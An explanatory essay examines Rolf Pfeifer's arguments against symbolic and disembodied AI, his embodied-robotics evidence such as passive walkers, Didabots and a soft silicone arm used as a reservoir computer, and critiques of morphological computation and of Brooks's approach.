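# Rolf Pfeifer's critique of disembodied and symbolic AI

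## What does Pfeifer claim, and why does he reject symbol processing?

Rolf Pfeifer (born 1947) is a Swiss computer scientist who holds that intelligence requires a body acting in the physical world. He studied physics and mathematics, took a doctorate in computer science at ETH Zurich, and then did three years of postdoctoral research at Carnegie Mellon and Yale. He later directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Zurich. When he retired in 2014, *30 years of AI with Rolf Pfeifer* (Labhart, 2014) credited him and the laboratory with almost three decades of influence on robotics and AI. His main books are the textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), written with Christian Scheier, and *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006), written for non-technical readers with his former doctoral student Josh Bongard. In the winter of 2003–2004 he lectured from Tokyo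 by video link to students in Beijing, Jeddah, Warsaw, Munich and Zurich. The series later became the ShanghAI Lectures, which have run since 2009.

Pfeifer argues against symbol processing, the approach that treats thinking as the rule-governed manipulation of abstract symbols, regardless of the hardware. He also argues against disembodied systems more broadly, meaning programs that work on data people supply and have no body with which to gather their own. The neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s did not satisfy him because a network can lack explicit symbols and still be disembodied. He considers a system embodied if it senses and acts in the world and the shape and materials of its body affect how it behaves, so a computer inside a casing is not enough.

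### Thinking as computation

Symbol processing, or classical AI, took shape in the 1950s and guided the field until the mid-1980s. Pfeifer and Bongard give it the slogan "cognition as computation". Its best-known statement is the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon, two of the field's founders, proposed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award. They claimed that being a physical symbol system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. Such a system stores symbols, combines them into larger structures and transforms those structures by rules. The hypothesis implies that anything that acts intelligently, including a person, is a system of this kind, and that any such system has the potential for intelligence. "Physical" means only that something must carry the symbols, such as paper, a computer or a brain.

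Newell later wrote down the condition that symbols must meet if they are to represent the world. He called it the law of representation:

decode[encode(T)(encode(X))] = T(X)

Here X is a situation in the world and T is a change to it. Encoding puts both into internal form, the program applies the encoded change to the encoded situation, and decoding turns the result back into a description of the world. The law holds when that description matches what the change produced. Suppose a lift is at the second floor (X) and goes up three floors (T). A program encodes the situation as 2 and the change as "add 3", computes 5, and decodes 5 as "the lift is at the fifth floor". The real lift is also at the fifth floor, so the law holds.

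A program that records a lift's floor as a number is an easy case for symbol processing. Someone has decided in advance that the number stands for a floor and knows how to read the output, and when the lift moves, little else that the program has to record changes. In *Symbols, patterns, and behavior* (1996), Pfeifer criticized relying on both conditions. He wrote that any model of the real world has to relate to that world somehow, and that the world keeps changing, is hard to predict and can be only partly known. Classical AI had developed through work on chess, checkers and theorem proving, where neither issue causes much trouble.

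Pfeifer first listed the more familiar complaints. Symbolic programs failed in situations their designers had not foreseen, ran too slowly on real robots, learned through mechanisms added afterwards, and worked step by step, whereas a brain does many things at once. Engineers might fix these faults without changing the basic idea, so he based his case on three other objections.

### Grounding, the frame problem and situatedness

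The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols inside a system come to mean something to the system itself and not only to its users. Pfeifer's example is a price in a database. The program relates the entry to other entries and processes it by rule, which works because the people who use the database know what a price is. A robot that acts on its own has no user to interpret its symbols. If it contains symbols at all, he concludes, their meaning has to come from the robot's own experience of interacting with the world. Classical AI researchers had largely assumed that they could leave this problem for later. Kirsh's *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, revised in 1990, lists among the field's big issues the proposition that researchers can study cognition as a disembodied process without solving symbol grounding.

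Pfeifer thinks a different design avoids the problem, though he does not solve it either. Suppose a robot learns to distinguish small pegs from large ones by trying to pick them up and finding that the large ones are too heavy. It has formed the category through sensory-motor coordination, in which its own movements shape its sensory input, so nobody needs to attach a meaning afterwards. Pfeifer cites studies of infants, who seem to form concepts in a similar way. This account is plausible for pegs, but the 1996 paper has no comparable account for things that cannot be picked up, such as prices. Many of the symbols that interested classical AI stood for such things.

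The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969, is the difficulty of keeping an internal model up to date as the world changes without checking endless irrelevant consequences. If the model consists of statements, any of them may become false at any moment. Objects do not normally vanish, for example, but ice cubes in the sun do. A designer can reduce the checking by assuming that everything stays put unless a rule specifies otherwise, but then, when the robot moves a saucer with a cup on it, the model keeps the cup in its old position. Pfeifer and Bongard compare such a model to a city map. A coarse map for a geography lesson needs little upkeep, while one that includes roadblocks and current traffic needs correcting almost continuously.

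Pfeifer illustrates the problem with a story from *Cognitive Wheels*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot called R1 must rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 has in memory that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it does not infer that moving the wagon will move the bomb, and the bomb goes off. In Newell's terms, the law of representation has failed because the decoded result leaves the bomb in the room, while the actual result, T(X), has it outside with the robot. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their last model, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the door, adding to a list of thousands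 of implications to ignore.

Dennett drew a conclusion that supports Pfeifer less well. He called the frame problem everyone's problem, because people also have to anticipate the effects of their actions, and any theory of how they do this must explain how they find the few effects that matter. He thought AI deserved credit for discovering the problem. On this reading, the story counts against a particular way of using stored knowledge and gives no reason to think that a body would help.

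Pfeifer bases his rejection of symbol processing on situatedness. A situated agent acts from its own point of view, using what its sensors register and what its experience adds to the present situation. He contrasts this with the "sense-think-act" cycle of classical robots, in which the machine recognises the objects around it, updates its model, infers the likely effects of various actions, makes a plan and only then moves. Such planning runs into a combinatorial explosion even in artificial worlds with fixed rules. In the real world, complete models are unattainable and partial ones take a great deal of computation to maintain. A situated agent avoids much of that computation because it can look at the world again whenever it needs information.

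Looking would not have saved R1, however. It already had the bomb's position in memory, but it had not worked out that pulling the wagon would also move the bomb, and no sensor can detect the consequence of an action not yet taken. A situated robot might notice the bomb rolling out behind it and let go of the wagon. That is a decent policy where mistakes show up early and do little harm, but Dennett chose a case where they do not. Pfeifer concedes that nobody will eliminate the frame problem entirely. He advises keeping it small by giving a robot no more modelling capacity than its sensors and limbs can use.

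Throughout his critique, Pfeifer distinguishes behaviour as an observer describes it from the mechanism that produces it, a distinction he calls *frame of reference*. He illustrates it with Simon's example of an ant crossing a beach. The ant leaves a winding, complicated track, which an observer could describe as the execution of a complicated plan. Yet the ant may only be following a rule like "obstacle on the left, turn right", with the track's complexity coming from the arrangement of the pebbles. Pfeifer says behaviour belongs to the interaction of agent and environment, so it is a category error to treat a description of behaviour as a description of what is in the agent's head. The example shows that complicated behaviour need not come from a complicated plan, but it provides little evidence about whether human reasoning also works without plans and symbols.

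### Why neural networks did not satisfy him

Neural networks looked like the obvious alternative to symbol processing. They consist of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths, or weights, the system adjusts from examples. Pfeifer grants that they answer most of the familiar complaints, since they tolerate noise and damage, handle unfamiliar inputs, and have learning built in. He then asks where the categories in two famous networks came from.

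NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg published in 1987, turns English text into speech. It processes text through a window of seven letters, because the pronunciation of a letter depends on its neighbours. Each position in the window has one input node for every letter of the alphabet, so seven nodes are on at a time. Activity passes through a hidden layer to output nodes that stand for features of speech sounds. During training, the program compares the output with the correct pronunciation of the middle letter, as coded by linguists, and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After tens of thousands of examples, the network can pronounce words that were not in its training data, and it still works when researchers randomly alter the weights or remove some connections. Some hidden nodes also come to respond to vowels but not to consonants.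 Nobody had programmed this distinction, and commentators described it as emergent.

Pfeifer was not impressed that the network came to separate vowels from consonants. He cites an analysis by Paul Verschure, who found that only about 5% of the features used to code vowels are also used to code consonants. The linguists' coding scheme had already separated the two groups, so the network recovered a distinction its designers had put in. The input letters and output sound features are also human categories. The speech generator produces real sound, but that sound is never fed back to the network. The argument about coding has the firmest support of any in the paper because it rests on a count, though only for one coding scheme.

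Pfeifer went on to infer that NETtalk would never perform at a human-like level, however much anyone improved it. This does not follow from the rest of his argument. An ungrounded network does not understand what it reads aloud, but whether it must therefore read badly is a matter for experiment, and he gives no relevant measurements. He makes the same inference from missing meaning to limited performance in his later writing.

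A defender of neural networks could reply that NETtalk had a teacher, but other networks learn without one. Teuvo Kohonen's self-organising maps are the standard example. Every input node connects to every unit in a map layer, and each unit in that layer excites its close neighbours and inhibits those further away. As inputs arrive, the map gradually forms its own categories without being given the correct answers. Kohonen used such a map in a "phonetic typewriter". When he fed it the frequency patterns of speech, it formed classes that resembled phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. However, these classes lasted 10 milliseconds, while phonemes last 40 to 400.

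Pfeifer calls this an important step in the right direction but denies that it grounds anything. Kohonen had selected the speech samples to cover the range of possible phonemes and had processed them before the map received them. The map sorted the inputs, but a person had already decided that it would sort speech sounds. In his view, both networks leave unexplained why an agent should categorise the world at all, or attend to some sensory stimulation and ignore the rest. His example is a robot collecting uranium ore on unknown terrain. The robot has no prepared set of training patterns, because its sensor readings depend on where it has just moved and in turn affect where it moves next.

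Pfeifer's own account of robot design weakens this contrast. He says that a designer who chooses wheels, infrared sensors and a reflex to turn away from obstacles has already decided what is good for the robot. So the uranium collector depends on its designer's preselection, just as the map does. The remaining difference is that the robot's own actions determine what data it gets. Pfeifer and Bongard kept this distinction in 2006, when they described the neural networks of psychology as "mostly disembodied" because they learned from prepared data and collected none in the environment through a body.

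Embodiment also changes what representation means. In NETtalk, people did the encoding and decoding described by Newell's law, whereas in a robot the physics of the body does both. Pfeifer points out that interpreting the weights of a robot's network therefore requires knowing how its sensors and motors work and where they are placed. For the same reason, he rejects the compromise of adding symbolic reasoning on top of a robot's sensory-motor skills. The sensory-motor level would use categories the robot had built, while the symbolic level would use the designer's, and he sees no reason why the two should fit. He does not object if engineers get such a hybrid to work, but he predicts that it will teach them little about intelligence.

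Deep learning, which trains much larger networks on much more data, did not change Pfeifer's view. In his lecture *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, given ten years after the book of the same name, Pfeifer (2017) described AlphaGo as an algorithm and "entirely disembodied" software. The program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but Pfeifer wondered how well it would play if the board shrank from 19 by 19 lines to 18 by 18.

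### The thesis and its limits

In their 2006 book, Pfeifer and Bongard state the thesis in two ways. They first say that by embodiment they mean that "intelligence always requires a body". Then, "more precisely", they ascribe intelligence only to embodied agents, meaning physical systems whose behaviour others can observe as they interact with their environment. The first version is a claim about the world that a sufficiently capable program could refute, while the second reads like a decision about how to use a word, which no program could refute. Elsewhere they plainly intend the stronger first claim, since they call the body a prerequisite for any kind of intelligence. But that claim is hard to test, because they decline to define intelligence and regard it as largely a matter of taste whether a given behaviour deserves the name.

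They start from categorisation. A creature that cannot tell food from non-food, or danger from safety, soon dies. The distinctions it can draw depend on its morphology (the shape of its body and the kinds and placement of its limbs and sensors) and on materials such as skin and muscle, because these determine what stimulation reaches the brain. More abstract categories develop from the basic ones. They cite George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who argue that even mathematics rests on bodily metaphors, as when a point "moves" towards infinity. From this they hypothesise that the body shapes cognition in general, including reasoning and language.

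They rightly call this a hypothesis. Few people would dispute that an animal's sensors limit the distinctions it can draw, but the later steps need much more support. Even if all of them hold for human beings, they only describe how human concepts came about. They do not yet rule out the possibility that a system could acquire similar abilities in another way, for instance from the written records of people who have bodies.

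Pfeifer and Bongard's harshest claim in the opening chapter is that computational theories of intelligence are "doomed to failure from the very outset". They make it while discussing the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to outperform human brains once they had enough processing power. They object that he treats intelligence as a function of computing power alone. Their claim is about explanations of what intelligence is. By itself, it does not predict that programs will fail at particular tasks, although the book also contains such predictions.

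Pfeifer and Bongard also credit classical AI with algorithms inside search engines, word processors, data-mining systems and the controls of lifts and trains, and they call chess programs that beat almost anyone "a considerable achievement indeed". They say that abstracting from the hardware is one of the main reasons computing spread throughout the world. They are much more critical of expert systems, programs that captured specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and that many companies went bankrupt trying to sell. They also criticise classical computer vision, which they say fails miserably when lighting and positions are not controlled as they are in a factory, the speech systems of the time, and CYC, a project begun in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge as a vast collection of statements. Overall, they conclude that the classical approach did well at what people find difficult,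 such as chess and logic, and badly at seeing, walking and getting dressed.

They can praise the products and dismiss the theory because AI has two branches. One develops useful algorithms or robots. The other tries to understand intelligence, and they call an embodied perspective "mandatory" only for that branch. Pfeifer had drawn the same line in 1996, when he said that he might prefer a weaker chess program to a stronger one if the weaker one embodied psychological principles of perception and memory and the stronger one merely searched. This distinction explains his calm about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. In *The Study of Intelligence*, the first chapter of their textbook, Pfeifer and Scheier (1999) attributed the victory mainly to the machine's speed and wrote that nothing had changed fundamentally.

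The division may protect Pfeifer's position too well, because any success by a disembodied program can be classed as a useful algorithm and no longer count as evidence about intelligence. In this form, the thesis predicts very little about what software will be able to do. Pfeifer and Bongard accept a similar restriction when they set aside software agents, such as programs that search the internet, and add that many of the book's conclusions do not apply to them or to computer programs in general. Anyone who cites the book as proof that a program cannot match human performance has to supply that argument separately, or look for it in Pfeifer's specific predictions about language and common sense.

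## What do his robots show about the body's part in intelligence?

Pfeifer's evidence that the body matters comes largely from robots. Pfeifer and Gomez, in *Interacting with the real world*, call the method "understanding by building". A researcher who wants to know how an insect walks, or how a monkey grasps a banana, builds a robot that does something similar and studies what makes it work. Robots have an advantage over animals because a researcher can change the body and keep the program, or the reverse. But observers may credit a robot with plans it does not have, a mistake Pfeifer warns against with his idea of the frame of reference.

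Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, extend Simon's ant example. If the ant were a hundred times larger and kept the same rule for avoiding obstacles, it would walk more or less straight, because pebbles would no longer be in its way. Moving a hand in a straight line, by contrast, looks simple but takes complex control. An observer who sees only the behaviour can therefore overestimate or underestimate the complexity of what goes on inside.

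### Robots that gather cubes

The Didabots are simple teaching robots that behave rather like the ant. Each has two infrared sensors, which measure the light that nearby objects reflect, and a small neural network with a single rule, which is to turn away from whichever sensor is stimulated. The rule is meant for avoiding obstacles, but when researchers put the robots into an arena scattered with styrofoam cubes, after about 20 minutes the cubes were in a few clusters or along the wall.

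This happens because of where the sensors are. A cube straight ahead stimulates neither sensor, so the robot keeps going and pushes the cube along. It stops pushing when another cube at its side stimulates a sensor and makes it turn away. The two cubes now lie together, which makes a robot more likely to leave a third one there. Nothing in the network represents a cube, pushing or a cluster. With the sensors at the front of the robot, the same network makes it avoid cubes most of the time.

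That last comparison is the strongest part of the experiment, because only the body changed and the behaviour changed with it. It shows that nobody can predict what a robot will do from its program alone. It is much weaker evidence about how people tidy a room. A person can decide to put the cubes in a particular corner or to leave them where they are, but a Didabot can't make either decision. By Pfeifer's own distinction, "tidying" is the observer's word for what happens in the arena, so the clusters are not evidence that people can tidy without a plan.

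### Walking and gripping

Pfeifer uses the term "morphological computation" for the work that a body's shape and materials do in place of a controller or brain. His favourite example is the passive dynamic walker, which the engineer Tad McGeer introduced in 1990. It is a set of mechanical legs with no motors, sensors or computer that walks down a slope powered only by gravity. McGeer's original had four legs to keep it from falling sideways. A later version from Cornell University has two legs with knees, and arms that swing opposite to the legs to keep it balanced.

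Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012), in *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*, explain the walk as a combination of pendulums. The free leg swings forward like an ordinary pendulum, while the hips pass over the standing leg like an upside-down one. A third pendulum motion rocks the machine from side to side. The lengths of the leg segments, the distribution of weight and the shape of the feet determine these motions, and therefore the length and speed of each step. A conventional robot, by contrast, has to plan the path of every joint and force the joint to follow it.

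The walker can also recover from small disturbances. Walking repeats a cycle of movement, and a well-built machine drifts back towards that cycle after a slight disturbance. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe a similar case, a simulated one-legged hopper with a motor at the hip and a spring in the lower leg. When it meets a step in the ground, its hopping becomes irregular and then settles down again, although the signal to the motor never changes.

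Engineers have added small motors to such walkers so that they can cross level ground. The powered robots from Cornell and from Delft sense only whether a foot is touching the ground, and their motors receive simple on/off commands once per step. Their efficiency can be compared with that of other walkers by a measure called the mechanical cost of transport:

cost of transport = positive work done by the motors / (weight × distance travelled)

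A lower figure means less work for the same journey. The Cornell robot scored 0.055 and the Delft robot 0.08, compared with an estimated 0.05 for people. Honda's humanoid Asimo, then a leading example of the conventional approach, scored an estimated 1.6, about 29 times the Cornell figure.

Asimo, however, could walk uphill and downhill and use stairs, whereas the original walker needs a slope of the right angle. Pfeifer and Gomez themselves call the range of places where the walker works "extremely narrow", and Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe a general trade-off in which the more a design exploits particular conditions, the more it depends on them. The energy figures therefore show that good mechanics can make walking energy-efficient, but not how much of the saving would remain in a robot that could do everything Asimo did.

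A gripper from 2010 applies the idea to hands. It has a balloon filled with ground coffee instead of fingers. A robot arm presses the balloon onto an object, and the coffee flows around it. A pump then removes the air, which jams the grains together and stiffens the balloon. The stiffened balloon holds the object by interlocking with its shape, by friction and, where the rubber makes a seal, by suction. It can lift a steel spring or a raw egg without sensing the shape of either, whereas using a conventional robot hand would normally require calculating where to place each finger. The gripper failed to pick up a thin disk, and Hoffmann and Pfeifer accept that finer manipulation may need better sensing and control. The gripper also depends on something else to choose the object and position the arm.

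### How movement structures what a robot learns from

Walking and gripping are mostly physical tasks, so it is not very surprising that a body's physics can handle much of them. Pfeifer also makes the more ambitious claim that a body makes perception and learning easier. The fly's eye is a simple example. When the fly moves forward, objects at its side cross its field of view faster than objects near the front, in proportion to the sine of their angle from the direction of flight. The eye's facets are packed more densely at the front, which compensates for the difference. A point at a given distance therefore takes the same time to cross each facet, so the whole eye can use identical motion detectors without extra circuitry to correct for the angle.

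Pfeifer and Scheier took up the harder question of how an agent learns categories. They began with experiments by the roboticist Stefano Nolfi on the Khepera, a round robot about 5 cm across. Nolfi placed it in front of walls and small cylinders and recorded readings from six infrared sensors at 180 orientations and 20 distances. He then trained neural networks to identify the object from a single set of readings. Networks without a hidden layer classified 22% of the patterns correctly, and those with one classified 35% correctly. Increasing the hidden layer from four units to eight did not help.

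These percentages exaggerate the networks' weakness, because many of the failures came from positions where the object was too far away to register or was behind the robot, which had no sensors there. No learning method could have classified those readings. But the networks also failed at some positions very close to the object, and those failures support Pfeifer and Scheier's explanation that the same reading can come from either object.

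They describe the difficulty with a distinction from Andy Clark and Chris Thornton. In a type 1 problem, the pattern is visible in the data as given. In a type 2 problem, it appears only after someone or something transforms the data. Clark and Thornton's example has two input numbers and one output:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
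| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A first input of 1 gives no clue to the output, which is 1 in one such row and 0 in the other. Once a learner subtracts one input from the other, it is obvious that the output is 1 when the inputs differ by exactly one. Pfeifer and Scheier suggest that a robot can sometimes transform its inputs in this way by moving, without any such calculation.

Nolfi's next experiment supports them. He used artificial evolution to produce networks to control the robot's movements, starting with 100 random networks and repeatedly copying the 20 best with small mutations. After 100 generations, the robots found the cylinder and stayed near it. They constantly moved back and forth and slightly from side to side in front of it, which kept them within a small range of angles and distances. However, these robots had an easier task as well as better data. They were selected for time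 spent near a cylinder, while the earlier networks had to identify the object from every position.

In their own experiment, Pfeifer and Scheier put a Khepera robot with a gripper in an arena with 15 small and 15 large cylinders. It had to learn to carry the small ones, which were 1.5 cm wide, to a home base and to ignore the large ones, which were 4 cm wide and too heavy to lift. Each of its eight infrared sensors could give about 1,000 different readings, so there were roughly 10<sup>24</sup> possible combinations. The readings for the two sizes also overlapped as the robot approached.

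The robot had three simple processes, which made it move forward, avoid obstacles and turn slightly towards anything at its side. Together they made it circle whatever it met, and it did not try to classify the cylinders as it approached. Circling a small cylinder requires a tighter turn, so the robot's two motors differed more in speed around small cylinders than around large ones. Whenever it lifted a cylinder, a learning signal strengthened the sequence of sensor readings and movements that had led up to the lift. At first the robot tried to pick up everything, but later it stopped trying to lift the large cylinders.

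Pfeifer and Scheier then measured how much circling had simplified the data. They used a statistical test that estimates how many independent dimensions are needed to describe the non-random variation in a set of readings. They found four dimensions in readings from randomly chosen positions, two when the robot was approaching a cylinder, and one when it was circling. This is good evidence that an agent's own movements can make a learning problem much easier by reducing the number of dimensions in its sensor readings.

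The experiment does not show that movement is the only solution. Pfeifer and Scheier themselves list another, which is to improve the internal processing so that the learner transforms the data itself. Their robot also did not discover circling, since they had designed the processes that produced it. Six or eight crude sensors with a range of about 5 cm give a stationary learner very little information. A photograph contains far more, and neural networks have since learned to recognise many kinds of object from photographs alone.

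Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, describe a later experiment that found a similar benefit in a more complicated robot. Puppy has four legs, with motors in its hips, springy knees and pressure sensors in its feet, and it had to identify the surface under it from the sensor readings. The results were significantly better when the classification took account of the robot's gait, and longer stretches of running improved them further. The same reading can mean different things in different gaits, so it helps a learner to know what the body was doing. But a program given recordings of the sensor readings and the gait could use that information just as well. Something has to move to produce such data, but the experiment doesn't show whether the learner itself has to move.

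### A silicone arm as a computer

Pfeifer also helped test whether a body can perform calculations in a more literal sense. In *Information processing via physical soft body* (2015), Nakajima, Hauser and colleagues hung a soft silicone arm in a tank of water. The arm was 44.7 cm long and resembled an octopus's tentacle. A motor turned its base from side to side, and ten sensors along its length measured how far it bent.

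Their method is called reservoir computing. It normally uses a network of randomly connected units, the reservoir, which mixes each new input with traces of earlier ones. The connections inside the reservoir stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights with which its signals are added up at the end. In this experiment the arm took the network's place. The researchers turned a changing input number into commands for the motor, and the water and silicone turned those movements into a complicated pattern of bending. A computer then calculated the output from the ten sensor readings, s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>10</sub>:

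output = w<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>s<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>10</sub>s<sub>10</sub>

A weighted sum like this has no memory and cannot multiply one input by another, so the arm has to provide whatever memory or multiplication a task requires. The researchers used five standard tasks called NARMA systems, in which each new value depends nonlinearly on earlier values and inputs. The easiest depends on the previous two time steps and the hardest on the previous twenty, and the arm had to reproduce all five at once. The researchers trained the weights on 5,000 time steps of about 0.03 seconds each and tested them on the next 5,000. They ran 20 trials at each of seven input speeds.

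The arm did better than a simple linear formula on every task and at every speed. This shows that the arm contributed something, though the formula was easy to beat because it used only the current input and so had no memory. Nakajima and colleagues also compared the arm with simulated reservoirs of ten units. The best-tuned reservoirs did better than the arm in every condition. The arm did about as well overall as reservoirs with arbitrarily chosen settings, and significantly better than them on the five-step and ten-step tasks at the two slowest speeds. Its accuracy fell as the tasks required more memory.

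Nakajima and colleagues conclude that soft bodies can provide computation "on top and for free", because an arm already has other uses. This overstates the case for their set-up, which needed ten sensors, a computer to find the weights and an input slow enough not to overheat the motor. The arm also did not use the results for anything. They were useful to the researchers, who could have run a better calculation on the computer beside the tank.

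### Does the body compute?

The arm performed a recognisable calculation, but this is harder to say of the walker or the coffee balloon. In *What Is Morphological Computation?* (2017), Müller and Hoffmann argued that the body's contribution is "rarely computational, in any useful sense of the word". They point out that Pfeifer and Bongard's definition, in which the body performs processes that the brain would otherwise have to perform, can mean two things. A good body may reduce the total computation a task requires, in which case the body itself does not compute, or the total may stay the same, with the body computing part of it.

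Müller and Hoffmann sort the standard examples accordingly. The walker and the gripper have bodies that make control easier, and the fly has an eye that makes perception easier. They reserve "morphological computation proper" for rare cases such as reservoir computing, where people use a body to compute. This sorting is persuasive, but it is awkward for Pfeifer. In the silicone arm, people chose what the motor commands stood for and how to read the result. He had objected to the same dependence on human interpretation in symbolic programs and in NETtalk.

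Matej Hoffmann worked in Pfeifer's laboratory and wrote with him about embodiment. In *The body is not there to compute*, Hoffmann (2025) calls offloading computation to the body "only a metaphor". The walker was not designed to compute, he argues, so it does not compute unless everything does. He accepts that soft arms can serve as reservoirs but describes them as demonstrations with little practical use so far. He also recalls Pfeifer telling him that the researcher Inman Harvey, after one of Pfeifer's talks, agreed with all of it except that he would call it "morphological non-computation".

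Hoffmann was replying to Pitti, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi (2024), who in *Informational Embodiment* treat the body as a communication channel and measure how much information it can carry. By their measure, one motor with 1,024 positions is equivalent to ten motors with two positions each, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. They hope this will help engineers decide how many sensors and motors a robot needs and where to put them. Hoffmann doubts that it will. Efficient codes remove redundancy, but animals are robust partly because they can make the same movement in many ways. He thinks that evolution shaped bodies to survive and act with little energy, and that engineers would do better to optimise a robot's performance directly.

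Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, defends the broad view that Hoffmann rejects, counting any physical process as computation if it usefully contributes to an agent's behaviour. On this view, a springy leg that finds a good foothold on rough ground is computing, and so is a brain. They perform different kinds of computation, much as digital and analogue computers do, and each kind makes certain problems easier to solve. This avoids a sharp line between brain and body, but it makes the term so broad that calling the walker a computer means little more than that its mechanics help it to walk.

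The broad view also gives Pfeifer less support than it seems to. Brock thinks the different kinds of computation are probably equivalent in principle, although some are far more practical for a given job. If so, a digital computer could in principle do the body's share of the computation, though less efficiently. Brock adds that nothing is disembodied in a practical sense, because every program runs on some physical device, which removes the contrast Pfeifer wants to draw. On Hoffmann's narrower view, the body does something other than computing. A robot plainly needs a body to walk, but it does not follow that it needs one to prove a theorem.

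### From walking to reasoning

In 2012 Hoffmann and Pfeifer acknowledged that their case studies stopped short of planning, abstract reasoning and language. They also said it was fair to ask whether experiments with cylinders, or with simulated agents that catch circles and avoid diamonds, would scale up to harder problems. Pfeifer and Gomez go further and argue that grasping an object produces matching sensations in the hand and eye, and that such correlations are a prerequisite for higher levels of cognition. The correlations are real, but their paper reports no experiment in which a robot without them fails to develop higher abilities.

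A recent study shows that a robot's body can tell two images apart without anything like a brain. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Morphological Cognition*, evolved simulated soft robots made of small blocks. Some blocks expand and contract continuously, while others change size according to the brightness of one pixel in an image. The robots had no neural network or other controller, yet they moved left when the image showed a handwritten 0 and right when it showed a 1. People would normally call this task cognitive, but it was very small, since evolution used a single example of each digit and one successful robot relied on only six pixels.

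These robots and the agents that caught circles existed only in computer simulations. Pfeifer and Scheier require an embodied agent to be a physical entity but add that the entity can be simulated. Simulation is a sensible way to run experiments, but allowing it weakens the claim that intelligence needs a physical body. If a simulated body provides the same benefits, the loop between action and sensation is what matters, and software can contain such a loop.

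The most developed proposal for how movement could lead to thought relies on forward models, which predict what an agent will sense if it makes a particular movement. A running animal needs them because feedback from its legs arrives too late. Hoffmann and Pfeifer suggest that such a model can later run by itself, letting the agent try out an action without performing it. They cite a robot that distinguished passages from dead ends by simulating a drive through them. On this account, imagination begins with bodily experience. They add that an embodied approach need not reject computation or internal representations, though both ideas may need broadening.

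This is a plausible account of how animals came to plan, but it gives the body a different role from the one it has in the walker. The body contributes nothing while the agent is imagining, but it matters because it supplied the experience from which the agent built its model. To show that only a body could supply that experience, researchers would have to compare a robot that learned by moving with a program that learned from records of other agents' movements. None of these experiments included that comparison.

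## How does his position differ from those of Brooks, Varela and the enactivists?

Pfeifer and Bongard credit Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, with turning AI research towards robots. In the mid-1980s Brooks proposed that researchers should forget about symbol processing and high-level reasoning and study how a machine copes with the real world. Pfeifer shares this starting point, but he explains behaviour mainly by a robot's shape and materials, whereas Brooks concentrated on how to organise its controller. The enactivists, who build on the work of the biologist Francisco Varela, think that neither approach gives a robot any concerns of its own.

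### Brooks's layers and the case for insects

Brooks's best-known paper, "Intelligence Without Representation" (1991), attacked the central model of the world on which classical robots relied. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) described his replacement for that model, the subsumption architecture. It divides a controller into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour by itself. None of the stages in a classical controller, such as perception and planning, could produce behaviour alone.

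Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with nearer objects pushing harder. The next made the robot wander in a random direction, which changed about every ten seconds, and the top one steered it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one's signals, but the lower layer kept working, so Allen still avoided obstacles while it crossed a room.

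Brooks's group applied the method to walking with Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram. They added its layers one at a time, so that it could first stand, then walk without sensing anything, then adjust to rough ground, lift its feet over obstacles and follow a person's body heat. The controller had no central record of the robot's position, or even of the position of a whole leg. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since it is always up to date and a robot only has to sense it.

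Critics thought Brooks rejected internal representation altogether. The historical article *Intelligence without Representation*, which shares its main title with his paper, quotes his reply that he had rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but allowed "partial models of the world". His robot Toto even made maps, as a network in which each landmark had its own active process.

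Brooks chose insects because of an argument from evolutionary time. By his dates, evolution took about 3 billion years to get from single cells to insects, but less than half a billion to get from insects to people. He inferred that moving about and sensing a changing world are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are "rather simple" once a creature can do both. This assumes that elapsed time measures difficulty. Also, almost all of the 3 billion years had passed before the first fish, so the argument counts a great deal of evolution that has little to do with robots.

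Brooks considered a rival reading, in which evolution sped up because symbols had emerged. If so, researchers could start with symbols without first building insect-level intelligence. He answered that mobile robots built on symbols had performed worse than physically grounded ones, but this didn't show how well symbols might work for tasks that require no movement. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, questioned the need for robots more directly, arguing that researchers could study complete agents in real-world software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper.

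### From control to materials

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) named situatedness and embodiment as the cornerstones of the new approach, and Pfeifer's critique relies on the same two ideas. During the 1990s Brooks argued that robots had reached insect-level intelligence, and he turned to a humanoid called Cog. Pfeifer and Bongard object that insects also handle objects, find their way across deserts, build complex housing and care for their young. If insect-level intelligence is the hard part, as Brooks claimed, then most of the hard part was still unfinished when he turned to Cog.

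They also thought that building robots was not enough. Many researchers had programmed robots directly for each task, which took a lot of computation and produced slow, unnatural movement. Pfeifer proposed relying more on the robot's body and less on computation. A comparison of two walking robots shows how this differs from Brooks's approach.

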